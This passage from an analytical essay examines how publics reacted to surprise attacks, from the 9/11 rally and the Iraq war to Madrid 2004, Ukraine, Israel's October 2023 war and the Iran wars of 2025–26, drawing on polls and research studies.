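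Bergen finds no evidence that this was the plan before the attack, but there is at least one earlier hint of it. Abdel Bari Atwan, a newspaper editor who interviewed bin Laden in November 1996, remembers him saying that he could not fight the Americans on their own mainland, and that he would count it "the greatest success" to bring them to fight on his own ground. *Bin Laden Message to Europe* (Cole, 2009) quotes the remark as evidence that bin Laden schemed to bring Western troops to Afghanistan, but bin Laden made it four years before he decided on the attack. *The bin Laden 9/11 strategy* (2011), a column in the Bangor Daily News, argues that he had every reason to keep such a plan quiet, since it required American troops to kill large numbers of Muslims.

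Bin Laden had less reason to keep it quiet in private letters. Yet in 2010 he complained to an associate that American deaths in Afghanistan were minuscule compared with those in Vietnam. Even in the 2004 video he said that the results had "exceeded all expectations," which would be odd if he had planned them. The first reading therefore fits the evidence better. The two readings are similar, though, because both end with the Americans tired and going home. Bin Laden may have expected one blow to achieve this and, when it did not, decided that it would take a war.

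### The response

George W. Bush had taken office after a disputed election, and his popularity was middling before the attack. The jump in his approval afterward was the largest Gallup had ever measured. The second largest, 18 points, came when his father went to war with Iraq in 1991.

| Gallup poll | Approve of Bush |
|---|---|
| 7–10 September 2001 | 51% |
| 14–15 September 2001 | 86% |
| 21–22 September 2001 | 90% |
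| 2–4 November 2001 | 87% |
| 20–22 September 2002 | 66% |

The 90% is also the highest approval rating Gallup has recorded for any president. Trust in government rose too. In October 2001, 60% of Americans told Gallup they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, the highest level in three decades. In the Pew Research Center's series, trust was back to about 40% by the next summer.

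On 14 September Congress authorized the president to use force, by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House, where Barbara Lee of California cast the only vote against. The same day Congress unanimously approved $40 billion in emergency spending. In October it passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate.

The war in Afghanistan began on 7 October, after the Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden. In a Gallup poll that month, 88% of Americans approved of it. A few hundred CIA officers and special forces soldiers directed air strikes for Afghan militias already fighting the Taliban, and Kabul fell in five weeks. A longtime associate of bin Laden, cited by Bergen, estimated that 1,600 of the 1,900 Arab fighters living in Afghanistan were killed or captured. Bin Laden escaped into Pakistan, but his letters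 show that al-Qaeda was shattered and could no longer carry out international terrorism, Lahoud writes in the Army War College's War Room.

Very few Americans had to take part in the war, and most of those who approved of it had no need to consider enlisting. Recruiting offices received far more calls and visits than usual, and some famous volunteers, such as the football player Pat Tillman, gave up a great deal to enlist. But the number of people on active duty rose only from about 1.39 million in September 2001 to 1.41 million a year later.

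### Patriotism or a silent opposition

The political scientist John Mueller gave the rally effect its classic definition in a 1970 article on presidents' popularity. He counted an event as a rally point if it was international, involved the United States and particularly the president directly, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused. He excluded domestic crises, such as strikes and scandals, because they tend to divide people, and gradual changes, such as a slow increase in bombing, because few people notice them on any given day. The 9/11 attacks met all three conditions. Although they happened on American soil, they were international because foreigners carried them out.

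Mueller's list identifies which events produce rallies but doesn't explain why they do. The patriotic explanation is that people under threat identify more strongly with their country and support the president as its representative, whatever they think of his work. Richard Brody proposed another explanation in *Assessing the President* (1991). Most people judge a president by what they hear in the news, and much of the criticism they hear comes from the opposing party. In a sudden crisis, the opposition knows less than the White House and fears looking disloyal, so it keeps quiet. The public then hears mostly support and expresses it to pollsters. If Brody is right, a crisis in which the opposition objects from the start should produce no rally.

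Patriotism surged and the Democrats stopped criticizing Bush in the same week, so the 2001 attack cannot show which of the two raised his approval. One detail favours patriotism. In polls taken after the attack, Gallup found that majorities blamed airport security, the CIA and the FBI for letting it happen, and about a third blamed the Bush administration. If 86% approved of Bush, at least about a fifth of Americans approved of him despite blaming his administration.

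The way the rally faded gives Brody more support. According to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002), approval fell fairly steadily by about six points every three months. The loss was mostly among Democrats. Digital Alaska News' *Americans united after 9/11. When did we rip back apart?* reports that nearly nine in ten Democrats approved of Bush two weeks after the attack. A year later fewer than half did, 42 points below the Republicans, and by then Democratic leaders were attacking him again over the economy and, in part, over Iraq. Democratic voters might have turned away from Bush without their leaders' criticism, since they had liked him least to begin with. Still, patriotism seems to explain the size of the jump in approval better, while the behaviour of politicians seems to better explain how long it lasted.

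### Anger and anxiety

Bin Laden needed Americans to be frightened enough to want to leave the Middle East, and many were frightened. But whether frightened people back down depends on how angry they also are. Psychologists find that anger, which people feel when they can blame somebody, makes them more confident and more willing to take risks. Anxiety, which they feel when a threat is uncertain and out of their control, makes them more cautious.

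Jennifer Lerner and three colleagues tested this about two months after the attack and published the results in 2003. They recruited 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 from a national survey panel and randomly assigned them to groups. One group wrote about what made them angry about the attacks and saw news material chosen to make them angrier. Another wrote about what made them afraid and saw material chosen to increase their fear. All participants then estimated the chances of various events and gave opinions on policy.

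The angry group saw less risk in the world and planned fewer precautions than the frightened group. Participants overall put their own chance of being hurt by terrorists within a year at about one in five, far above the actual risk. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in how angry or afraid they felt accounted for 60–80% of that gap. The angry group was more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas, while the frightened group was more supportive of building ties with Muslim countries.

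Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the emotions must have caused these differences. But Lerner and her colleagues did not ask about going to war. Leonie Huddy and others did, in a telephone survey of 1,549 adults between October 2001 and March 2002. People who thought another attack was likely were more in favour of military action. People who felt very anxious were less in favour of it, approved less of Bush and were more likely to want the United States to stay out of world affairs. The survey could also reflect the reverse effect, since someone who dislikes war may be anxious because one has started. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that emotions affect people's views on war. They also show why the policy debate after an attack can move towards war or away from it. In 2001 most Americans expected more terrorism but only a minority were very anxious, so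 the angry response prevailed.

An attack with no known author probably shifts the public's reaction towards anxiety. In the weeks after 9/11, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. The letters closed Senate offices, and demand for antibiotics soared. The FBI did not blame the army scientist it held responsible until 2008, so for years there was nobody to retaliate against, although some officials and journalists suspected Iraq. Congress took precautions instead, spending billions on vaccines and drugs against biological weapons.

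### How unusual 9/11 was

Much of what people believe about terrorism and public opinion comes from studies of 9/11. Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, combines 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, covering more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries between 1985 and 2020. It converts every result to a correlation, which is 0 when terrorism and an attitude are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.

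The average correlations were small, at 0.126 with hostility towards outsiders, 0.131 with conservative attitudes and 0.090 with rallying around the nation and its leaders. Godefroidt translates the first two into points on a 0-to-100 thermometer scale of how warmly people feel about a group. On that scale, terrorism moves somebody who starts at 50 by about 7 points.

The rally effect varied widely by country. It averaged 0.155 in American studies, 0.004 (indistinguishable from zero) in Israeli ones, and 0.053 elsewhere. Studies that referred explicitly to 9/11 averaged 0.224, and the rest averaged 0.061. By the same conversion, the effect is about 12 points on the thermometer for 9/11 and about 3 for other attacks. Godefroidt suspects that much of the rally effect in the literature is a rally around President Bush.

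Even the small numbers may be too high. Nearly half the studies measured people only once, so a link between worrying about terrorism and holding conservative views may exist because conservatives worry more about terrorism. Studies that measured actual exposure to an attack found weaker effects on hostility and conservatism than studies that asked people how threatened they felt. Godefroidt also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results on rallies. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) similarly found that much of the European evidence for rallies came from a few outliers, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

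The Israeli figure is a useful warning, but it does not show that Israelis never rally. A harmful event is much more likely to unite people when it is the first of its kind. Attacks in Israel were frequent in the years studied, and people learned little new from each one. Before the 2001 attack, most Americans had never considered that their country could be hit at home.

### Madrid, March 2004

On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, Islamist militants exploded ten bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid and killed more than 190 people. The next evening about eleven million people, over a quarter of the population, marched against terrorism. Despite this apparent unity, voters threw out the conservative People's Party, which most polls had put several points ahead. The Socialists won with 42.6% of the vote to 37.7%, and turnout rose to 76%, from 69% four years earlier. The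 new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, ordered Spain's 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq the day after he took office.

Spaniards complained that their government had misled them about the bombing, while some commentators concluded that terrorists had frightened a democracy into retreat. The government blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group, which had killed more than 800 people over the decades. On the day of the attack, Spanish diplomats persuaded the UN Security Council to condemn ETA by name. Police found a van that day with detonators and a tape of Koranic verses, but the interior minister went on calling ETA the main suspect. On 13 March police arrested three Moroccans, and crowds gathered outside the governing party's offices to demand the truth before they voted. The government had a motive to blame ETA because voters knew it for its hard line against the group, whereas an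 Islamist attack would remind them of Iraq, where Spain had sent troops although about nine in ten Spaniards opposed the war.

The economist José García Montalvo estimated the attack's effect on the election by using the votes of Spaniards living abroad, who had voted by post before the bombs went off. He compared the shift in their votes since earlier elections with the shift among people who voted in Spain on 14 March, and concluded that the People's Party would have won without the attack. This works only if voters abroad would otherwise have shifted as voters at home did. It also can't separate the effect of the bombs from that of the government's handling of them, because both fell between 11 and 14 March. In a survey by Spain's state polling institute after the election, a little over a quarter of voters said the attack had influenced them, and for many of them the effect was only that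 they decided to vote.

The government's false claim that ETA was responsible probably mattered a good deal. By Saturday the opposition had begun to speak out, and the question before voters had changed from who had attacked Spain to whether the government was lying about it. But the lie was damaging because of Iraq. A government whose foreign policy had broad support would have had less reason to blame ETA and less to lose if voters learned the truth.

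The bombers may have understood some of this. A document posted on a jihadist website in December 2003 argued that Spain could take only two or three blows before public pressure forced it out of Iraq. But the terrorism scholar Fernando Reinares traces the decision to attack Spain to a meeting in Karachi in December 2001, before the Iraq war began. Either way, most Spaniards already agreed with the attackers' demand that Spain leave Iraq, and Zapatero had promised before the attack to bring the troops home. Spain kept fighting al-Qaeda, and later in 2004 it sent more soldiers to Afghanistan.

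### From Afghanistan to Iraq

On the evening of 11 September, according to the 9/11 Commission, Bush promised to "make no distinction" between the terrorists and those who harboured them. This extended the conflict from a small network to states. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* points out that the United States responded to both Pearl Harbor and 9/11 by expanding what it considered its vital interests. Hitler's declaration of war gave the United States a second enemy in 1941, but in 2001 the government had to choose one itself.

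Iraq had no part in the attack, and the Commission found no working partnership between Iraq's government and al-Qaeda. But an aide's notes show that on the afternoon of 11 September the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, asked whether the information was good enough to justify hitting Saddam Hussein as well as bin Laden. The official case that developed in 2002 was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and might give them to terrorists. Bush argued that after 9/11 the country could not risk waiting for proof.

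Public support for invading Iraq rose after 9/11 but had fallen almost to its earlier level by the time Congress took up the question in autumn 2002. Gallup found that 52% of Americans favoured an invasion to remove Saddam in February 2001, 74% in November 2001 and 53% in August 2002. Yet in a *Washington Post* poll of August 2003, 69% thought it likely that Saddam had been personally involved in 9/11, a belief that officials had encouraged by mentioning the two together.

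Congress voted for war with Iraq in October 2002, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Most House Democrats voted against it, but enough Democratic senators voted in favour to make it look like a national decision. The president was still popular, the midterm elections were less than four weeks away, and politicians who had opposed the 1991 war remembered how their opposition had looked after a quick victory. The rally behind the president had faded among Democratic voters, but it still influenced the politicians who represented them. The attack had also changed how White House leaders saw risk. They had once been content to contain Saddam, but now thought they would be blamed for any danger they had left alone.

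The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 with well over 100,000 troops, when it had about 10,000 in Afghanistan. It found no stocks of weapons of mass destruction. According to Brookings' *The History of al Qaeda*, the invasion "helped rescue al Qaeda" by seeming to prove bin Laden right about American intentions and drawing a new generation of jihadists to Iraq.

The invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq were *backlash* in the full sense, since the United States would almost certainly have launched neither without the attack. The backlash was also badly aimed. Pearl Harbor had angered Americans at a state with a fleet and a capital, so the war against Japan could end in surrender. Al-Qaeda had no such targets once it lost Afghanistan, and the public was still angry enough for leaders to direct that anger elsewhere. Unity silenced people who might have objected, which is useful when leaders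 have picked the right enemy but harmful when they have not.

Bergen estimates that the wars cost $6 trillion or more and killed over 7,000 Americans, along with hundreds of thousands of Afghans, Iraqis and others. Spread over twenty years, the money comes to about 2% of American output a year, a heavy expense but far from bankruptcy. Bin Laden also failed to drive American forces out of the region. American troops left Saudi Arabia in 2003, as he had demanded, but the United States opened many new bases in the countries around it. The Taliban did return to power in 2021, ten years after his death.

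### Compared with 1941

| | After Pearl Harbor | After 9/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed in the attack | about 2,400 | about 3,000 |
| President's approval | 72% to 84% | 51% to 90% |
| Votes in Congress against using force | 1 | 1 |
| Armed forces | 1.6 million in 1941, 9.0 million in 1943 | 1.39 million in 2001, 1.43 million in 2003 |
| Military share of output | 11% in 1941, 42% in 1944 | 2.9% in 2001, 3.8% in 2004 |
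| Income taxes | raised | cut |

The first three rows look alike, and by approval ratings the country was more united in 2001. The others hardly belong to the same kind of event. By the formula in the first section, the war effort grew over three years by a factor of

$$\frac{W_{2004}}{W_{2001}}\approx1.09\times\frac{3.8}{2.9}\approx1.4.$$

The same calculation gives 3.4 for the three years after North Korea's attack and 5.2 for 1941 to 1944. Not all of the 1.4 after 9/11 was due to the attack, because the administration had already asked in June 2001 for about $33 billion more for defence, an increase of roughly a tenth. Spending on homeland security rose faster, from about $17 billion a year before the attack to about $42 billion in 2003. The government also hired more than 50,000 airport screeners in about a year, which was a real mobilization of people, though a tiny one for an economy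 of this size.

One reason is that there was little for the factories to do. Building more tanks could not beat an enemy with fewer than two thousand Arab fighters in Afghanistan, and the existing armed forces overthrew two governments without much strain. The other reason is that the government asked very little of the public. Two weeks after the attack, Bush urged Americans to fly again and take their families to Disney World. He had cut taxes in June 2001 and cut them again in May 2003, two months into the war in Iraq.

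So nobody found out how much Americans were prepared to bear. Later evidence suggests they would have accepted less than the 2001 polls implied. In October 2004 the House rejected a bill to bring back the draft by 402 to 2. In 2005, when recruits faced a harder war, the army fell more than 6,000 short of its target of 80,000.

The occupation of Iraq did create a need that industry could have met. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers in vehicles without armour, and in December 2004 a soldier asked Rumsfeld why his unit had to search rubbish dumps for scrap metal to bolt onto its vehicles. Rumsfeld replied that the limit was how fast factories could produce armour. That week, the company that armoured the army's Humvees said it could raise output from 450 a month to 550 and was waiting for the order.

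## Ukraine, Israel and Iran: surprise attacks of 2022–2026

When a Russian army set out to take Kyiv within days in February 2022, Ukrainians had to decide whether to surrender, a choice Americans did not face in 2001. The attacks on Israel and Iran tested their victims differently. Hamas raided Israel in October 2023 but was far too weak to conquer it, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026 without sending an army to occupy it.

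### Crimea, 2014

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in about three weeks, almost without fighting. President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protest. A few days later, on 27 February, soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament in Simferopol. They surrounded Ukrainian bases, the occupiers held a referendum on 16 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula two days later. Fewer than a third of the nearly 20,000 Ukrainian military personnel there later left for the mainland, and many of the rest joined the Russian forces.

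Ukraine lacked nearly everything that helps a victim resist. The government in Kyiv was only days old, and many people in Crimea did not accept it. At a security council meeting on 28 February, the acting defence minister said that the whole country could gather about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers, according to minutes Ukraine released in 2016. Only the acting president voted for martial law. Vladimir Putin denied until April that the soldiers in Crimea were Russian, which gave everyone who preferred to wait a reason to do so. Giving in also seemed to require little sacrifice. A Ukrainian sailor living in Sevastopol could keep his home and earn more in the Russian navy.

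The loss of Crimea and the war that followed in eastern Ukraine produced a slow backlash. Ukraine roughly doubled its defence spending as a share of GDP, to a little over 3%. By 2022 it had a much larger army, and many of its soldiers had fought in the east.

### Ten days to take a country

Russia planned the 2022 invasion as if little had changed. The Royal United Services Institute in London, drawing on Ukrainian general staff data, reported that the plan allowed ten days to take control of the country. On the second day of the war, Putin urged Ukrainian soldiers in a televised address to take power into their own hands.

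He could have found some encouragement in Ukrainian polls. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) found just before the invasion that only 37% of Ukrainians trusted President Volodymyr Zelensky. But in another KIIS survey that month, about 58% said they would resist an invasion, including 37% who said they would do so with weapons. Even if most of those who said they would take up weapons were boasting, they represented around ten million adults, and Russia invaded with fewer than 200,000 soldiers.

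The Ukrainian government was partly surprised too, although the Americans had announced that the attack was coming. Gat notes in his INSS article that the government took the Russian build-up for a campaign of threats. It therefore had few troops north of Kyiv. On the first morning, helicopters landed a few hundred Russian paratroopers at Hostomel airfield outside the city, so that transport planes could bring in more. Ukrainian troops fought them and shelled the runway, and the planes did not land. Russian columns got stuck on a few roads, where Ukrainian artillery and small infantry teams attacked them. By early April the Russians had left the Kyiv region.

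The United States had offered to help Zelensky leave. On the evening of 25 February he filmed himself outside his office with his prime minister and closest aides and told Ukrainians that they were all still there. In Moscow in October 1941, people had telephoned government offices just to hear whether anybody would pick up. Zelensky's video let a whole country see that its government had stayed. Six months before the invasion, the Afghan president had fled Kabul, and the Taliban took the city the same day. The Modern War Institute lists the collapse of the Afghan forces and the resilience of Ukraine among the things that surprised Washington about its own partners.

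Zelensky's decision cannot explain all of the resistance, because the defenders of Hostomel were fighting before he made the video. It probably mattered more to the officials, mayors and volunteers who were deciding that weekend what to do. According to the defence minister, almost 100,000 people joined the Territorial Defence Forces, a volunteer-based reserve, in the first ten days. A poll by the Ukrainian firm Rating on 1 March found 80% ready to defend the country with weapons. Its question differed from the KIIS one, so the gap between the two figures is not an exact measure of the increase.

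The Ukrainian economy shrank by about 29% in 2022, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the military share of output rose from 3.2% to 34%. By the formula in the first section,

$$\frac{W_{2022}}{W_{2021}}\approx0.71\times\frac{34}{3.2}\approx7.5.$$

This does not count donated weapons. Ukraine could afford such a share because foreign governments paid for many of the pensions, salaries and other civilian costs that the state could no longer cover. Aid therefore raised the maximum $s$ as well as adding to $W$ directly. The Kiel Institute, a German research centre, counted about €267 billion of aid of all kinds in the first three years. Few victims in earlier wars had such help without allies fighting beside them.

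### What Ukrainians would concede

Ordinary polls ask people whether they want to fight on, but rarely specify the losses that would involve. *At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) used an experiment on 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 to try to find out what losses they would accept. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025.

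Respondents saw pairs of strategies that Zelensky might follow and chose one from each pair. The strategies varied at random in five features: civilian deaths, military deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, the territory Ukraine would give up, and whether it would end up fully independent, neutral or under a Russian-controlled government. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could calculate how much each one changed the chance that a strategy would be chosen.

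In a 2022 experiment, respondents were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it involved a Russian-controlled government, and 20 points less likely if it involved recognizing Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian. In the second experiment, these effects fell to about 31 and 12 points. The ranking of respondents' priorities changed less.

| | July 2022 | December 2024–January 2025 |
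|---|---|---|
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government whatever the cost | 79% | 76–77% |
| With that excluded, chose full territorial integrity whatever the cost | 72% | 65% |

To test whether they had understated the harm of the war, the researchers gave half of the second sample much higher figures. The highest number of military deaths rose from 24,000 over three months to 160,000 over a year, and the highest nuclear risk from 15% to 45%. The answers hardly changed, and tripling the nuclear risk increased its effect by only 4 points.

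If people were weighing deaths against benefits, deaths should also have put them off less when a strategy offered greater benefits. Dill and colleagues found no sign of this. Respondents preferred fewer deaths when both strategies led to the same political result, so they had noticed the deaths but ranked avoiding them below independence.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to real decisions because respondents were told each strategy's likely outcome. They decided what to sacrifice for a result without having to weigh the risk of not getting it. Somebody who would accept 160,000 deaths for full independence might refuse them for a one-in-three chance of it. Belief in victory fell from 97% at the start of the invasion to 88% at the end of 2024, which could make people readier to compromise even if they valued independence as much as before.

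In both experiments, people more affected by the war were more willing to concede territory or neutrality. This counts against the idea that suffering always hardens people. But the researchers found no link between how heavily Russia had shelled a place and how much opinion there had changed since 2022.

### Four and a half years of polls

For several years, KIIS has asked Ukrainians whether they trust Zelensky and whether they are ready to endure the war for as long as necessary. Each telephone survey covers about 1,000 people in territory that Ukraine controls, so the surveys miss the millions who have left and those under occupation.

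| KIIS survey | Trust Zelensky | Ready to endure as long as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022, before the invasion | 37% | – |
| May 2022 | 90% | – |
| December 2024 | 52% | 57% |
| Late January 2026 | 61% | 65% |
| Early March 2026 | – | 54% |
| April 2026 | – | 48% |
| July–August 2026 | 55% | 61% |

Zelensky's rally was larger than Bush's after 9/11 and faded more slowly, with support for him still at 77% in December 2023. A continuing threat probably sustains a rally better than one that most people stop noticing, and Ukraine held no elections that would have given rivals a reason to attack the president. According to Dengi.ua's *Trust in Zelenskyy Has Declined, but Ukrainians Do Not Support Elections*, 57% of Ukrainians in the latest survey wanted to hold elections only after the war.

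Between the spring and summer of 2026, Ukrainians' trust in Zelensky fell slightly, while their willingness to endure the war rose 13 points from its April low, as Aris (2026) reports in *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*. Many people who no longer trust him evidently still want to hold out.

The winter of 2025–26 also tested how bombing affects resolve. In January, Russian attacks on power plants left cities without heat in temperatures as low as –25°C. DW reports that 88% of Ukrainians thought the attacks were meant to force a surrender, and that 65% were ready to endure, up from 62% in December. *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable*, an analysis on the website Re: Russia, concluded that the bombardment had not weakened the spirit of resistance. That was a fair reading of the January surveys, but the share ready to endure dropped 11 points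 by early March and another 6 by April, far more than sampling error would produce. The cold may have worn people down with a delay, or news from the peace talks may have discouraged them, but the drop was not permanent.

Ukrainian opinion on a settlement depends heavily on the terms offered. Babel's *Only 9% of Ukrainians support elections during hostilities* reports that in December 2025, 72% would have approved a plan that froze the front line and gave Ukraine security guarantees. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians ready to endure war as long as needed, survey shows* (2026) reports that 74% called Russia's plan completely unacceptable. When KIIS asked in January about handing over the whole Donetsk region in return for guarantees, 52% were firmly against and 40% were ready to agree, according to Babel.

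Expected outside help mattered less to Ukrainians' resolve than one might think. The United States nearly stopped giving new aid in 2025, and the share of Ukrainians who trusted it fell from 41% to 21% in a year. Over the same year, the share ready to endure the war rose from 57% to 63%. European governments replaced much of the missing money, so these figures don't show how Ukrainians would have felt with no help at all.

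Saying that one is ready to endure a war is also easier than fighting in it. In 2022 Ukraine turned volunteers away. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that the authorities were looking for about two million people for avoiding the draft and that some 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. This change fits Harrison's model of a stable but rising share of defectors better than the polls do, although many of the absent soldiers have served for years with no date for going home.

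### Israel, October 2023

On 7 October 2023 about 4,000 raiders from Gaza broke through the Israeli border in some 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Wirtz, in Military Strategy Magazine, writes that Israel had held a copy of the plan for at least a year but thought Hamas incapable of carrying it out. Israeli intelligence expected no more than a few breaches, and the border units were at half strength because of a holiday. Gat, writing for INSS, adds that the security services had no informer among the thousands of men who spent the night preparing.

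Hamas had aims well beyond the massacre. According to Wirtz, it hoped to seize and hold the land between Gaza and the West Bank, and its men got about halfway, to the Ofakim area. Israeli soldiers later found minutes of ten Hamas leadership meetings on a computer in Gaza, and the *New York Times* described them in October 2024. The leaders had first considered attacking in 2022 but waited while they tried to persuade Iran and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement, to join in. They thought the quarrels within Israel that year made it a good time to strike. The *Times* got the minutes through the Israeli government, which was at war with Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran, but it had outside experts examine them and checked their contents against other evidence.

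Hezbollah began firing rockets the next day but did not invade, and the West Bank did not rise up. Kim Il Sung had counted on a similar uprising in 1950. Wirtz suggests that Hamas may also have inferred from Israel's earlier restraint that it would respond with air strikes rather than an invasion.

In the summer of 2023, thousands of Israeli reservists said they would stop volunteering for duty if the government kept weakening the courts. Within days of the October 7 attack, the largest of the protest groups turned its network into a relief organization. The army called up about 300,000 reservists in 48 hours, equivalent by population to about ten million Americans, and in many units more people reported than had been called. The opposition politician Benny Gantz joined an emergency war cabinet. In a Tel Aviv University poll later that month, fewer than 2% of Jewish Israelis thought the army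 was using too much firepower in Gaza.

Israelis rallied to the army and to each other, but not to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In a poll for the newspaper *Maariv* a week after the attack, 48% preferred Gantz as prime minister and 29% Netanyahu. Bush's approval rating had risen 35 points in the week after 9/11, which his government had also failed to prevent. One difference is that Israelis had been arguing about Netanyahu for years. Another is that his government had claimed Hamas was deterred, so the attack discredited a policy voters associated with him.

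That unity lasted only months. Gantz left the war cabinet in June 2024, accusing Netanyahu of political manoeuvring, and large crowds demanded a deal to free the hostages. By spring 2025 Israeli media reported that far fewer reservists were turning up, though the army disputed the lowest figures. Netanyahu's party regained some support after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024, but in most polls his coalition still fell short of a majority.

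Israel's war effort, by contrast, kept growing. SIPRI puts its military spending at 4.5% of output in 2022 and 8.8% in 2024, and because the economy grew slowly, spending itself also about doubled. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead by the ceasefire of October 2025. This is one of the clearest cases of backlash on record, and it fell mostly on the people of Gaza, few of whom had any say in the raid.

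### Iran, June 2025: two surveys, two countries

On the night of 12–13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and leadership, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold a round of talks. The first strikes killed the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the armed forces' chief of staff and several nuclear scientists. Netanyahu urged Iranians to rise against their government. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei named new commanders within hours, and Iran was firing missiles at Israel by the next evening. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

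No uprising took place. It is harder to say whether Iranians rallied, because the two best-known surveys, both from the same weeks, gave very different pictures of the country. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) used telephone interviews. GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025) used an anonymous online questionnaire distributed through a tool for getting around state censorship.

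| | Telephone, September–October 2025 | Online, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 | 30,372 |
| How the war went | 90% thought the missile attacks on Israel succeeded | 51% thought Israel achieved its aims, 16% thought Iran did better |
| View of the leadership | 52% trusted the authorities | 27% approved of Khamenei's performance |
| Building nuclear weapons | A slim majority in favour | 36% in favour, 49% against |

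GAMAAN argues that telephone interviews in Iran cannot give valid results, because people who fear the state hide or even reverse their opinions. Gallagher and colleagues checked for this with a list experiment. One group of respondents heard a list of harmless statements, and another heard the same list with a sensitive statement added, that they trust the authorities. Respondents gave only the number of statements they agreed with, so nobody revealed their answer to the sensitive one, but the difference between the groups' averages shows how many agreed with it. This method put trust at 44–47%, compared with 52% when people were asked directly, so fear seems to have inflated the direct answer by 5 to 8 points.

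The check works only for people who agreed to the interview, and the response rate was 50%. If 45% of respondents really trusted the authorities but only 25% of non-respondents did, the true figure would be 35%. Critics may be the more nervous group. Among the 22% of respondents who thought Iranians were generally afraid to voice political opinions, only 6% said they trusted the authorities.

GAMAAN has the opposite problem. Its respondents chose to take part and already used a censorship-evading tool. Such tools are common in Iran, and GAMAAN weights its sample to match the population's age, education and other characteristics, but weighting cannot fully correct for whatever makes a person want to answer. The sample of 30,000 doesn't remove this bias, because a larger sample reduces only random error. Actual trust in the government is probably somewhere between the two surveys' estimates.

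Even in the friendlier survey, the rally behind the government was small. President Masoud Pezeshkian's favourability was 65%, four points lower than a year earlier. The share who said officials did not care about people like them fell from 54% to 49%. Opinion on weapons moved much further. Seven in ten thought the war showed Iran had to be much better armed, and four in five wanted to rebuild the nuclear programme. The share whose main wish was for a safer and more secure country had doubled since March 2024, to 28%. The attack seems to have made many Iranians want a stronger defence without making them like their rulers more.

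### The war of 2026

Any rally had ended by January 2026, when protests that began among bazaar merchants spread across the country. The state put them down with mass killings and arrests. In GAMAAN's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and [39-Day] War* (2026), about a quarter of respondents said they had taken part. Of these, 71% cited dissatisfaction with the Islamic Republic as a reason and 62% cited prices, inflation and corruption, while only about 10% cited Donald Trump's declaration of support.

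On 28 February the United States and Israel began a full-scale attack and killed Khamenei. Iran could hardly have ruled out another attack this time, since a slight majority in the previous autumn's telephone survey had expected the war to resume within weeks. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and fired on Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates. A ceasefire came on 7 April, but talks in Pakistan failed, and by June the two sides were exchanging strikes again (ABC News, *Tehran says overnight US strikes render ceasefire 'meaningless'*, 2026). A deal that month did not last. In July, shortly before Khamenei's burial, Iran reported that new American strikes had killed 14 people (CBS News). Nine months into the war, the American navy was still blockading Iran's ports, Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials were threatening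 to stop everyone else's oil exports too (CBS News, *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*).

GAMAAN's June survey found Iranians divided over the war. About 42% called it military aggression against Iran, and nearly as many disagreed. Some 60% were satisfied that the Islamic Republic had been weakened, and 52% were not saddened by Khamenei's death, while 24% were. These figures have the same bias as before. The figures on support for foreign intervention are more informative, because respondents compared their own views before and after. About 8% had turned against it and 4% had come to support it, a small net loss of support. State television claimed in April that 87% of Iranians wanted to continue the war. *Who backs war now?* (Sinaiee, 2026) describes the ridicule that followed.

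A large part of the Iranian public, perhaps a majority, disliked the government enough to be pleased at its losses, but nobody overthrew it. The security forces had shown in January what they would do to crowds. An internet shutdown during the war also made it harder to organize, and in June 76% of respondents named prices and economic pressure among their main concerns. The result looks like the weary compliance of German civilians in 1944, though it showed less in factory work and more in the lack of mass protest.

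The public in the attacking countries did not rally much either. The University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026) puts Trump's average approval at 41% before the attack and 39% when the ceasefire began. In an Israeli poll that June, 92% of respondents thought Iran had won or gained more from the war, according to Dawn's *Poll finds Israelis believe Iran won Mideast war*.

### Killing leaders

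The 2026 attacks killed 52 senior Iranian military, security and intelligence officials, according to Iran International, an outlet critical of the government. The state replaced them, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba became Supreme Leader. In the autumn he warned that renewed fighting would have no ["geographical limitations" (CBS News)].

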